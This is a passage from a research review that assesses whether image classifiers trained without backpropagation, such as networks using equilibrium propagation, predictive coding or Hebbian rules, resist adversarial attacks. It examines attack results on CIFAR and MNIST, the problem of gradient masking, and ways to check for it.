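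Berriche and colleagues largely accept this explanation. They attribute the robustness to approximate gradients that make attacks harder, and they included the gradient-free attacks to show that the networks remained as vulnerable to those as before. They also call for attacks designed for these learning rules. Lin and Sengupta's hybrid attack already meets this need for ordinary networks.

### Examples made on other networks

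Random feedback might still lead a network to learn different features, even if it does not protect the network from a correct attack. *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss* cites a 2023 finding by Robertson and Koyejo that feedback alignment favours different kinds of solution from backpropagation. Adversarial examples made on a network trained with one rule might then work less well on a network trained with the other.

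Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021) found some evidence for this in *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*. They trained a VGG-16 network with both direct feedback alignment and backpropagation. Random feedback carried the error past one layer near the output, and backpropagation then carried it back through the convolutional layers. In the finished defence, they replaced that layer with an optical device that passes light through a scattering material. This multiplies the input by a fixed random matrix that neither the user nor the attacker knows.

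They made adversarial examples on an ordinary VGG-16 and tried them on other networks, using only images that both networks had classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, the defended network's accuracy was 15 to 45 points higher than that of a second network trained with backpropagation, and on CIFAR-100 it was 3 to 10 points higher. When they tested the parts of the defence separately, the training method alone accounted for this resistance, and adding the random projection reduced it.

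Resistance to transferred examples is weaker than true robustness. The examples came from a network trained with backpropagation, and they may work best on networks trained in the same way. An attacker who knew that the target had learned from random feedback could make examples on another network of that kind. The training method alone also gave no protection against attacks that estimate the gradient from the network's outputs, which agrees with BioTorch's result for Square. The defence resisted some black-box attacks, but that protection came from the optical layer and the conversion of its inputs to zeros and ones.

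This study does report a trade-off with clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a version of the defended network with about 80% clean accuracy resisted transferred adversarial examples better than one with about 85%. On CIFAR-100, the two versions had clean accuracies of about 68% and 72%, respectively. None of these networks was adversarially trained, so the results compare two versions of a defence and do not measure how much robust training lowers clean accuracy under a different learning rule.

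### Clean accuracy and robust training

*ROPUST* comes closest to that measurement because it starts from adversarially trained networks. Cappelli and colleagues took nine robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, froze their convolutional layers and replaced each classifier with a new one containing the optical device. They trained the new classifiers on clean images for ten epochs, using direct feedback alignment to carry the error past the device.

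Cappelli and colleagues report that replacing the classifier raised accuracy under AutoAttack for all nine models and lowered clean accuracy for only one. But the original models had already lost clean accuracy when they were trained with backpropagation, so the experiments do not show how much a network would lose if it learned to resist attacks through random feedback from the start.

The gain in robustness is also uncertain. The attacker did not know the device's random matrix and had to substitute another one when computing gradients, as in Akrout's experiment. In simulations where the attacker knew part of the matrix, even a rough estimate made the attack much stronger, although the best existing method for recovering the matrix did not reach that accuracy. Robustness to the Square attack also rose, but it rose just as much when the researchers retrained the model's original type of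 classifier on clean images, without the device or direct feedback alignment, and they could not explain why.

The other studies did not use adversarial training. Akrout; Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout; Lin and Sengupta; and Berriche and colleagues measured robustness only in networks trained on clean images. Their clean accuracies show how much accuracy is lost when another rule replaces backpropagation. With ResNet-20, for example, feedback alignment loses 20 points or more. Of the random-feedback rules discussed so far, only PEPITA has figures for how much robust training reduces clean accuracy.

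Lin and Sengupta point out that if an experiment to fill this gap computes its training attacks through the random feedback, the network learns only from weak examples and stays vulnerable. A small loss of clean accuracy would then be misleading, as PEPITA's may be. A valid experiment would update the weights through the random feedback but compute the attacks, in both training and testing, through the forward weights.

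## Experiments on equilibrium propagation, predictive coding and Hebbian learning

A network trained with feedback alignment classifies an image in one forward pass, as usual. Some other alternatives to backpropagation use networks whose layers exchange signals until their activity settles. If such a network resists attacks, the cause may be its structure rather than its learning rule. This problem is most serious for equilibrium propagation, which also has the most extensive results on adversarial attacks.

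### How equilibrium propagation works

Scellier and Bengio introduced the rule in *Equilibrium Propagation* (2016). It trains networks whose connections run both ways, so each layer receives signals from the layer above as well as the one below. To classify an image, the network keeps the input fixed and updates its activity repeatedly until it stops changing. The settled state is a minimum of an energy function, which assigns a number to every possible pattern of activity. For a network with one input x, one hidden unit h and one output o, the energy could be

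E = ½h² + ½o² − w₁xh − w₂ho

Training on one example then takes three steps:

1. In the free phase, let h and o settle. The settled output is the network's prediction.
2. In the nudged phase, add β · ½(o − y)² to the energy, where y is the target and β is a small number, and let the network settle again. The output moves slightly towards the target, and the two-way connection carries this change back to the hidden unit.
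3. Change each weight according to how much the product of the two activities it connects differs between the phases.

For w₂, with a learning rate of η, the update is

Δw₂ = η(hᵝoᵝ − h⁰o⁰) / β

The superscripts mark the nudged and free phases. The update is local because it uses only the activity of the two units the weight connects.

Suppose x = 1, w₁ = 0.6, w₂ = 0.5 and y = 1. The free phase settles at h = 0.8 and o = 0.4. With β = 0.1, the nudged phase settles at about h = 0.835 and o = 0.471. The updates, before scaling by the learning rate, are 0.353 for w₁ and 0.731 for w₂. Exact gradient descent would give 0.4 and 0.8, and the updates approach these values as β shrinks.

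Laborieux, Ernoult and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deep ConvNets*, reduced the error in the gradient estimate by adding a phase with −β, which pushes the output away from the target. In the example, comparing the two nudged states gives 0.407 and 0.806. In a network with four convolutional layers, adding this phase lowered the test error on CIFAR-10 from 86.64% to 12.45%, and changing the loss function lowered it further to 11.68%.

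### Attacks on equilibrium networks

Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024), in *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?*, attacked networks of this design on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They compared these networks with a vision transformer and with feedforward networks that had four convolutional layers and were trained by backpropagation, with either standard or adversarial training. They did not train the equilibrium networks on adversarial examples.

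Their gradient-based attacks computed gradients through the steps by which the network settles, which avoided the mistake of the early feedback-alignment studies. PGD took 20 steps. They ran the gradient-free Square attack on 600 images from each dataset. The table gives their accuracies for the convolutional networks, with an ℓ2 budget for PGD and ℓ∞ budgets for the other attacks. The adversarially trained networks were trained with ℓ2 budgets of 0.5 and 1.0.

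| Dataset | Training | Clean | PGD, 0.49 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Square, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Backpropagation | 88% | 15% | 56% | 5% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10 | Equilibrium propagation | 88% | 44% | 86% | 15% | 47% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, 0.5 | 82% | 71% | 83% | 21% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, 1.0 | 74% | 72% | 78% | 36% | 55% |
| CIFAR-100 | Backpropagation | 67% | 13% | 38% | 7% | 12% |
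| CIFAR-100 | Equilibrium propagation | 64% | 24% | 51% | 6% | 24% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial, 0.5 | 62% | 43% | 60% | 17% | 32% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial, 1.0 | 56% | 47% | 57% | 26% | 38% |

The Square results are the best evidence so far that a network trained without backpropagation can be more robust to adversarial attack. On CIFAR-10, the equilibrium network has the same clean accuracy as the backpropagation network and is 34 points more accurate under Square at 8/255. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, even with 600 images. Networks trained with random feedback had no such advantage under Square in the BioTorch benchmark.

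Testing with Square alone still overstates robustness. On CIFAR-10, the network adversarially trained with a budget of 0.5 has 50% accuracy under Square but only 21% under AutoAttack.

The equilibrium network's AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 are doubtful. The paper lists accuracies of 86%, 63%, 44% and 15% for four ℓ∞ budgets, and the same four figures for PGD with four ℓ2 budgets. No other network has matching rows, so the repetition is probably a copying error.

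The CIFAR-100 results do not have this problem, and they show an advantage for the equilibrium network only at small perturbation budgets. At 1/255, it is 13 points more accurate under AutoAttack than the backpropagation network. At 8/255, the usual budget, it has 6% accuracy and the backpropagation network has 7%.

Mansingh and colleagues also checked for gradient masking, the main worry with PEPITA. If gradients vanished as the network settled, letting it settle for longer would make PGD weaker. Instead, PGD became stronger, and its success levelled off after about 60 to 70 steps. The CIFAR-100 results are also evidence against masking. AutoAttack lowered accuracy much further than Square alone, so its gradient attacks must have found many adversarial examples that Square missed.

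Caution is still warranted because an equilibrium network works much like the optimisation-loop models that RobustBench excludes. The attacks may also have been weaker than usual, since the ordinary backpropagation network kept 5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, while *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* measured 0.00% for two ordinary networks at the same perturbation size.

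### What the average scores hide

Mansingh and colleagues summarise each network by its mean accuracy over all attacks and attack strengths. On CIFAR-10, this mean is 0.58 for equilibrium propagation, 0.43 for backpropagation, and 0.60 and 0.61 for the two adversarially trained networks. Equilibrium propagation therefore seems to give nearly all the robustness of adversarial training without its loss of clean accuracy.

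Averaging over budgets hides how quickly the equilibrium network's advantage disappears. Under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.07, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 86%, slightly higher than that of either adversarially trained network. At a budget of 1.00, its accuracy is 15%, compared with 35% and 52% for the adversarially trained networks and 11% for ordinary backpropagation. The average favors networks with high clean accuracy when it includes budgets too small to matter.

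Averaging over attacks is also misleading, because a mean gives partial credit for an image that survives Square but not PGD.

One of the averaged attacks, Carlini and Wagner's, has no fixed budget. It searches for a small perturbation that changes the predicted label, and a constant c sets how much misclassification matters relative to the perturbation's size. Its results are erratic. At c = 1.0, the equilibrium network has 29% accuracy on CIFAR-100 but 8% on CIFAR-10, which is the easier dataset.

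The published means also do not match the paper's detailed results. The 16 accuracies under attack that the paper lists for CIFAR-10 average 0.49 for equilibrium propagation, 0.26 for backpropagation, and 0.50 and 0.53 for adversarial training. The published means may include clean accuracy or results at additional attack budgets.

The study probably overstates how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy. The network with a training budget of 1.0 has 74% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 79% under the weakest PGD attack, so the clean figure seems too low. If the true figure is at least 79%, the drop compared with ordinary training is at most 9 points, not 14.

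The adversarially trained networks in the tables also differ greatly from the equilibrium network in clean accuracy. A fairer comparison would train the backpropagation network with a perturbation budget small enough to keep its clean accuracy at about 88%. Mansingh and colleagues trained networks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.05, but their tables omit these networks.

### Learning rule or architecture?

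The equilibrium network differs from the backpropagation network in more than its learning rule. It uses feedback connections, which the backpropagation network lacks, whenever it classifies an image. The backpropagation network applies batch normalisation after each convolutional layer, which rescales activity using averages over many images. In Laborieux and colleagues' design, the equilibrium network also keeps each unit's activity between 0 and 1, a limit that feedforward networks usually lack. Any of these differences could affect robustness.

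The missing control is the same recurrent network trained with backpropagation through time, which treats each settling step as a layer and applies the chain rule backwards through all of them. The architecture would explain the result if this control were as robust as the equilibrium network, and the learning rule would explain it if the control were much less robust.

Laborieux and colleagues trained networks with both backpropagation through time and equilibrium propagation, but measured only their accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the test error was 11.12% with backpropagation through time and 11.68% with equilibrium propagation. *Energy-Based Learning Algorithms* compares the task performance of seven learning rules on one recurrent architecture. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published adversarial attacks on a version of these networks trained with backpropagation through time.

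Theory suggests that the two versions would be similarly robust. Ernoult, Grollier and colleagues (2019) proved in *Updates of Equilibrium Prop Match Gradients of Backprop Through Time* that the two methods give the same updates, step by step, if the network has settled, its connections are the same in both directions, and β is close to zero. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) describes a related proof that equilibrium propagation is equivalent to recurrent backpropagation, another gradient method for networks that settle.

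Real training meets these conditions only approximately, so the learning rule could still have some effect. Laborieux and colleagues measured a training error of 4.98% with equilibrium propagation and 2.19% with backpropagation through time. They suggest that errors in equilibrium propagation's gradients reduce overfitting, much as dropout does. Nobody knows whether this also makes the network more robust.

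Other experiments test the effect of architecture more directly. *Benchmarking Spiking Neural Network Learning Methods with Varying Locality* (2024) reports that adding recurrent connections made spiking networks more accurate under FGSM attacks, with the training method unchanged. But settling to a fixed state does not guarantee robustness. Mansingh and colleagues cite work finding that deep equilibrium models, which also compute their answers by settling, need adversarial training or other defences, although researchers had expected them to be robust.

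Mansingh, Kenyon and Teti then trained feedforward networks to copy the settled activity of equilibrium networks, in *Distilled Feedforward Networks Are As Robust as Energy-Based Models* (2025). They report that the two kinds of network were similarly robust to white-box and black-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so feedback during classification is probably not essential. The result also suggests that a network can acquire this robustness without being trained by equilibrium propagation, as long as it has the right activity to imitate. It doesn't show whether the equilibrium networks' activity came from their learning rule or from their feedback connections during training.

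### Predictive coding as a training rule

Predictive coding is a theory from neuroscience in which each part of the brain predicts the activity of another and corrects its own activity when the prediction is wrong. As a training rule for classifiers, it usually works with the energy

E = ½ Σₖ ‖hₖ − fₖ(hₖ₋₁)‖²

where hₖ is the activity of layer k and fₖ(hₖ₋₁) is the activity predicted from the layer below. During training, the input and output are set to the image and its correct label. The hidden activity then settles to minimise E, and each layer's weights change to reduce its remaining error.

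In a network with one hidden unit and no nonlinearity, let x = 1, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1, so the output is 0.5. If the target is 1, predictive coding settles the hidden unit at 0.75, halfway between the 0.5 predicted from the input and the 1 that would produce the target. Each layer then has an error of 0.25. The updates are 0.25 for w₁ and 0.19 for w₂, while backpropagation would give 0.5 and 0.25.

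Predictive coding avoids the architectural problem of equilibrium propagation. After training, the output is no longer fixed, so a single forward pass gives the state of lowest energy. *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2025) uses this equivalence to switch between backpropagation and predictive coding when training the same network. An attacker could compute exact gradients with backpropagation whichever method trained the network, and any difference in robustness would come from the weights.

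Such a test no longer has to use a weak classifier. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) trained a ten-layer convolutional network by nudging the output instead of fixing it. The correct class was missing from the network's five best guesses for 13.23% of full-size ImageNet test images, compared with 12.2% for backpropagation. The study is about accuracy and scale, not adversarial robustness. As with equilibrium propagation, the updates approach those of backpropagation when the nudge is small, so there is little reason to expect a large difference in robustness. Training with the output fixed departs further from the gradient, so it would be a more informative test.

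Claims that predictive coding is robust can refer to other kinds of disturbance or other tasks. *Tight Stability, Convergence, and Robustness Bounds for Predictive Coding Networks* (Mali, Salvatori and Ororbia, 2024) proves that training is stable under small random disturbances for a class of smooth activation functions, which excludes the common rectified linear unit. Resistance to random noise does not imply resistance to adversarial attack. *Robust Graph Representation Learning via Predictive Coding* (2022) studies robustness in networks that process graphs rather than images.

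### Predictive coding as a correction step

Other researchers train the classifier as usual and use predictive coding to clean up its activity or input. *Predify* (Choksi and Mozafari, 2021) adds feedback connections to two pretrained image classifiers, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. These connections learn to reconstruct each layer's activity from the layer above, and the network uses the reconstruction errors to revise its activity over several steps. Choksi and Mozafari report better resistance to corrupted images and adversarial attacks. Mansingh and colleagues call such gains marginal and warn that they could be misleading because the attacks covered very few steps.

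Ganjidoost and Orchard (2024), in *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding*, instead put a separate predictive-coding network in front of the classifier. This network takes an attacked image, lets the pixel values change as it settles, and passes the altered image to the classifier.

| Dataset | Predictive-coding network, clean | Fully connected classifier, clean | Convolutional classifier, clean |
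|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 74.22% | 92.82% | 96.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 22.59% | 52.04% | 72.52% |

They made adversarial examples using only gradient attacks (FGSM, PGD and two others), and kept those that fooled the classifier. On MNIST, after the correction step, the fully connected classifier classified about 81% of these images correctly, and the convolutional one about 84%. The paper gives the attack budget as 0.75, without a unit. That would be implausibly large as a fraction of the pixel range, so it probably means 0.75%, or about 2/255, which is very small for MNIST.

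The attacks also targeted the classifier alone, so the attacker did not know about the correction step. An attacker who knew about it could compute gradients through both networks or use the Square attack on the whole system. The main results cover only images that the predictive-coding network had classified correctly before the attack, which excludes more than three quarters of the CIFAR-10 test set. The 82% and 65% improvements in the abstract are therefore not robust accuracies for the two datasets, and they do not show how much the correction would reduce clean accuracy on all images.

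### Hebbian and other local rules

Hebbian learning strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. In its basic form it uses no labels and no error signal. Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations*, trained hidden layers with a competitive version:

Δwᵢⱼ = η zⱼ (xᵢ − Σₖ zₖwᵢₖ)

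Here xᵢ is an input, zⱼ is the activity of hidden unit j, and the sum is the reconstruction of the input from all the hidden units. Each unit learns from the difference between the input and this reconstruction. With one hidden unit, inputs (1, 0.5) and weights (0.6, 0.4), the activity is 0.8 and the reconstruction is (0.48, 0.32). The difference is (0.52, 0.18), so the update is 0.8 times that, or about (0.42, 0.14), before multiplying by the learning rate.

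The output layer needs labels, so it combines a Hebbian update with weight perturbation, which changes the weights at random, measures whether the loss rises or falls, and adjusts them accordingly. In the main experiments, the rule also sets every negative weight to zero after each update. About 90% of the weights end up at zero, which is why the networks are called sparse.

| Network | Dataset | Inoue and colleagues' rule | Backpropagation |
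|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, any weights | MNIST | 95.46% | 98.26% |
| One hidden layer, nonnegative weights | MNIST | 90.77% | 94.47% |
| Ten hidden layers, nonnegative weights | MNIST | 91.33% | 11.35% |
| One hidden layer, any weights | CIFAR-10 | 46.07% | 55.27% |
| One hidden layer, nonnegative weights | CIFAR-10 | 33.98% | 36.28% |

Inoue and colleagues attacked the nonnegative networks with FGSM and a 40-step PGD attack in the ℓ∞ norm, with a step size of 0.01. They report that accuracy with their rule stayed stable under PGD up to a budget of 0.1 and then declined steadily, while accuracy with backpropagation fell sharply. These results appear to come from MNIST, where the usual budget is 0.3. Accuracy with an earlier Hebbian rule, by Krotov and Hopfield, declined gradually under FGSM but sharply under PGD, so the one-step attack had overstated that rule's robustness.

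Inoue and colleagues did not run a gradient-free attack and did not adversarially train any of the networks. Their backpropagation baseline was also unusual in forbidding negative weights, which lowered its clean accuracy on MNIST by 3.8 points and may have changed its robustness. A better baseline would be a backpropagation network without this constraint, adversarially trained to the same clean accuracy as the Hebbian network.

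Backpropagation strengthened connections from the edges of digits, which help to tell one digit from another, while the Hebbian rule favoured central pixels that many versions of a digit share. If the edge pixels are less reliable under attack, ignoring them might produce the usual trade-off, giving the Hebbian rule real robustness but lower clean accuracy.

Some recent Hebbian methods are more accurate than this on CIFAR-10. *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction* (2026) reports accuracy comparable to backpropagation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with convolutional networks. We would learn more about the trade-off by attacking classifiers this accurate than by attacking a network that classifies a third of images correctly.

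There is even less evidence for a local rule based on the timing of neural spikes. Gupta (2020), in *A More Biologically Plausible Local Learning Rule for ANNs*, trained networks with two small hidden layers to separate pairs of MNIST digits, such as zeros from ones, and pairs of species in the Iris flower dataset. Clean accuracy was somewhat lower than with backpropagation. Accuracy under FGSM was higher for most pairs at perturbation sizes of 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255, but Gupta tested no other attack.

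For spiking networks, *Benchmarking Spiking Neural Network Learning Methods with Varying Locality* reports that local rules looked more robust than backpropagation under FGSM. The advantage disappeared under backdoor attacks, which tamper with the training data and do not use gradients from the whole network. These attacks test a different weakness, but the pattern resembles the one Lin and Sengupta later traced to poor gradients.

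## Explanations for the differences between learning rules

Networks trained with alternatives to backpropagation often appear more robust, and PEPITA networks also appear to lose less clean accuracy during adversarial training. There are four main explanations. The separate pathway that carries errors back during training may produce weights that are harder to attack. Some rules may favour smoother functions, whose outputs change slowly as the input changes. The attacks may fail to find weaknesses that exist. The networks may also have learned the task too poorly to have much accuracy to lose. Several of these explanations could apply to the same network, but only the first two would make it a better classifier.

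### The feedback-pathway hypothesis

Tristany Farinha and colleagues attribute PEPITA's robustness to its feedback pathway, because PEPITA does not train the first layer with δ₁, the signal that gradient attacks use. But an attacker can compute gradients through any trained network, so the pathway can help only by producing weights that are harder to attack.

The lead of the correct class is its score minus the next highest score. An attacker with a small ℓ∞ budget ε can reduce this lead by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the lead's gradient with respect to the input. For the hypothesis to hold, PEPITA must produce weights that make this sum smaller relative to the lead.

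Nothing in backpropagation obviously makes the sum larger. With a learning rate of η and δ₁ held fixed, one update on an input x changes the loss gradient W₁ᵀδ₁ to

backpropagation: W₁ᵀδ₁ − η‖δ₁‖² x

PEPITA: W₁ᵀδ₁ − η(sᵀδ₁)(x + Fe)

where s = h₁ − h̃₁ is the difference in hidden activity between PEPITA's two passes. Since Fe is small, both rules shift the gradient along almost the same line, the direction of the input itself. They differ mainly in how far they shift it.

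The two-input network from the worked PEPITA update shows why the size of the lead matters. Before training, its output is 0.3, and an attacker who can change each input by 0.1 can lower the output by 0.060. After one training step, the attacker can lower it by 0.062 with PEPITA and 0.068 with backpropagation. But the PEPITA network has also learned less, so the attack removes a larger share of its output, 18% of 0.352 compared with 13% of 0.522 for backpropagation. Results from one step in a tiny network may not hold for fully trained ones, but a fair comparison needs networks that have learned equally well.

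Existing results count against the hypothesis that a separate feedback pathway explains adversarial robustness. PEPITA has the same feedback pathway at every learning rate, yet under PGD its networks lost almost all their clean accuracy at some rates and kept almost all of it at others. Backpropagation, which has no separate pathway, showed a similar jump on MNIST. Feedback alignment has a separate pathway but gave no advantage under the Square attack in the BioTorch benchmark. The pathway might still contribute in combination with another factor, such as a high learning rate.

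### Adding matched noise to backpropagation

Tristany Farinha and colleagues propose testing their hypothesis by adding noise to backpropagation's gradients to make them more like PEPITA's. The first version of their paper used random noise but did not match it to PEPITA in this way.

A method for matching the noise comes from a study of recurrent networks by Liu, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), *Beyond accuracy*. They split any approximate update ĝ into a part along the exact gradient g and a remainder r at right angles to it:

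ĝ = ρg + r, where ρ = ĝᵀg / gᵀg

For the first layer in the two-input example, ρ is 0.03 and the angle between PEPITA's update and the gradient is 19°. In a real network the angle would vary during training, so an experimenter would have to measure it repeatedly. The experimenter could then train three networks:

1. One with backpropagation's gradient multiplied by ρ, so that each step goes as far along the gradient as PEPITA's does.
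2. One with the same shortened gradient plus a random vector at right angles to it, as long as r.
3. One with PEPITA itself.

If the first network is as robust as the third, step length explains PEPITA's robustness. If only the second is as robust as the third, any inexact update of the right size would be enough. If neither is, the particular direction of PEPITA's feedback matters, as the hypothesis requires. The experimenter would need to test all three with gradient-free attacks, because noisy training can cause gradient masking.

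Research on differentially private training gives some idea of what to expect. This training limits how much a network can reveal about any one training example by shortening long gradients and adding random noise. *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Tursynbek et al., 2020) found that it lowered clean accuracy and could raise or lower robustness. With very large noise, privacy and robustness no longer conflicted.

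Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, tested a wider range of settings and attacks. They found that adding more noise to the gradients could reduce robustness, especially when the limit on gradient length was high. In some settings, private training caused gradient masking, which might explain the robustness that earlier work had reported. Adversarial examples made on ordinary networks also fooled private networks more often than examples made on private networks fooled ordinary ones. Gradient noise therefore does not reliably make networks robust, although PEPITA's errors are not random and might have a different effect.

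### Attacks with the wrong backward weights

In the early feedback-alignment studies, gradient attacks failed because the attacker used the random feedback weights. The network's true gradient was informative, but the attacker never computed it.

In the revised version of *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*, Lin and Sengupta (2025) distinguish this problem from the three standard kinds of gradient masking. Shattered gradients come from operations that have no useful slope, such as rounding. Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the network. Vanishing or exploding gradients are too small or too large for a computer to handle. In all three cases, the attacker differentiates the right network but still gets a poor direction for the attack.

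Lin and Sengupta's hybrid attack solves the problem of random feedback, but it cannot help with PEPITA, because Tristany Farinha and colleagues already used the forward weights. If gradient masking explains their results, the true gradients must have been uninformative, most likely because the output layer was saturated.

### How a saturated softmax removes the gradient

For class scores zᵢ, the softmax probabilities are

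pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Raising score k raises pₖ by pₖ(1 − pₖ) per unit and lowers every other pᵢ by pᵢpₖ. With squared error, L = ½ Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)², the chain rule gives

∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ · [ (pₖ − yₖ) − Σᵢ pᵢ(pᵢ − yᵢ) ]

When a network is confident and correct, pₖ for every wrong class and the bracket for the right class are all close to 0, so the whole gradient is close to 0.

With two classes and a probability p for the correct one, the size of the gradient for either score is

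squared error: 2p(1 − p)²

cross-entropy: 1 − p

The extra factor of 1 − p makes the squared-error gradient shrink twice as fast on a logarithmic scale.

| Lead of the correct class | p | Gradient, cross-entropy | Gradient, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 0.000089 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 20 | about 1 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

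FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one until the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The squared-error gradient falls below this when the correct class's logit leads by about 52, and the cross-entropy gradient when it leads by about 103.

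Tristany Farinha and colleagues trained with squared error, and their formula for the attack uses the same loss. They observed that PGD changed almost none of their PEPITA networks' correct answers, as would happen if the networks had leads above 50 on almost every correctly classified image. A high learning rate could produce such leads by making the output weights very large. They do not report the class scores, so this is a conjecture, but they could check it by counting the test images whose gradient is exactly zero.

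Ordinary training can cause this kind of failure. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot, and ran PGD on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles. For a ResNet-20 trained with no defence, the gradient was exactly zero on the first step for all 1,000 images. A smaller convolutional network had zero gradients for all 500 filled bubbles and none of the empty ones. A linear classifier had no zero gradients.

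Mahmood and colleagues found that limited numerical precision caused the zero gradients, because the computer stored the probability these networks gave one class as exactly 1. They avoided the problem by basing the attack's loss on differences between the scores before the softmax. Their networks used cross-entropy. With squared error, the gradients would have become zero even when the top class's score had a smaller lead over the others. Repeating PEPITA's PGD test with a score-difference loss would only require changing the attacker's loss function.

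### When AutoAttack also fails

Nonzero gradients can still mislead an attacker. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small denoising network in front of an image classifier. They froze the classifier and adversarially trained only the denoising network, for at most one epoch at a learning rate of about one millionth. The combined network was fully differentiable and kept the classifier's clean accuracy.

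The front end changes images so little that an attacker can ignore it. Boytsov and colleagues computed gradients through the classifier alone and applied the resulting perturbations to the whole system. The table compares this attack with AutoAttack on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Network with front end | Clean | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | With Square added | Bypass |
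|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 91% | 75% | at most 1% | 0% |
| Classifier adversarially trained at 2/255 | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Random choice among three such networks | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |

For the ordinary ResNet-18, Square alone exposed the problem. Square was less effective when the classifier had had some adversarial training. It was nearly useless when the system chose one of three networks at random for each query, and AutoAttack overstated that system's robust accuracy by more than 70 points. RobustBench excludes random models, but AutoAttack also overstated the robust accuracy of a single deterministic network by about 26 points (second row).

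This experiment is relevant to PEPITA because adversarial training created the masking. The training lowers the loss on whatever images the attack produces, and here a slight change to the image processing was enough to make the attack ineffective. Clean accuracy did not fall because the classifier never changed. PEPITA's small loss of clean accuracy could have a similar cause, although its networks have no front end.

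*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) describes another failure of AutoAttack, on a defence that combines predictions from several resolutions and several layers of a network. On CIFAR-10, the defence's accuracy was 88.9% on clean images and 61.8% under AutoAttack, but 3.5% under an attack designed for it, measured on 100 images. Perturbations made to fool the defended network had looked to people like the target class, which many researchers take as a sign of real robustness. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues warn that arguments from human vision can help build intuition but are not trustworthy evidence. The same caution applies to learning rules that appeal to researchers because they resemble the brain.

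### Diagnostic checks

Researchers can use several checks to detect gradient masking:

- **Larger budgets.** Accuracy should fall to zero once the budget covers the whole pixel range, unless the network always gives the same answer. Boytsov and colleagues' masked networks kept some accuracy even then.
- **Gradient-free attacks.** These should normally do less damage than gradient attacks. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 in the same study had 42% accuracy under PGD and 53% under a version that estimated gradients from outputs. With a masking front end on an ordinary ResNet-18, the order reversed, to 88% and 5%.
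- **Transferred examples.** Perturbations made on a similar network, or on a simplified copy of the target, should not work better than a direct attack.
- **Plots of the loss.** Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues plotted the loss along a direction leading to an adversarial example and a random direction at right angles to it. The surface was full of spikes, which became much smoother when they switched off the defence's randomness.
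- **A network with known adversarial examples.** They also retrained the final layer so that every input had an adversarial example nearby. The defence's original attack found one for only 60% of inputs.

PEPITA's results contain one warning sign of gradient masking, since 40 steps of PGD did hardly more damage than a single step. The evidence is less clear for Inoue and colleagues' Hebbian networks. Their accuracy declined steadily once the PGD budget passed 0.1, so the attack did find adversarial examples. But accuracy can also decline slowly in a network with masked gradients, and only a gradient-free or transferred attack would show whether PGD missed many other adversarial examples.

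### Smoother functions

Many sets of weights can fit the same training data, and the training procedure influences which set a network ends up with, an effect called implicit regularisation. A learning rule could make networks more robust if it favoured weights that make the output change slowly with the input.

PEPITA's second forward pass seems a possible source of such a preference, because it uses altered inputs. Training on noisy inputs can make a function smoother. For a linear prediction wᵀx with target y, adding random noise of variance σ² to each input changes the average loss to

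½(wᵀx − y)² + ½σ²‖w‖²

The second term penalises large weights, which would make the prediction more sensitive to an attack.

PEPITA's alteration of the input differs from random noise in ways that weaken the smoothing effect. The alteration disappears once the network classifies an example correctly and confidently, and with ten classes it is always a combination of the same ten fixed patterns. With the feedback matrix that Dellaferrera and Kreiman used for CIFAR-10, even a confidently wrong answer would change a typical pixel value by only about 0.006, one fiftieth of the 0.3 that the attacker is allowed. PEPITA also learns from the difference between two passes and does not minimise the loss on the altered input. Smoothing by noise is therefore unlikely to explain resistance to such a large attack.

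### Evidence from optimisers

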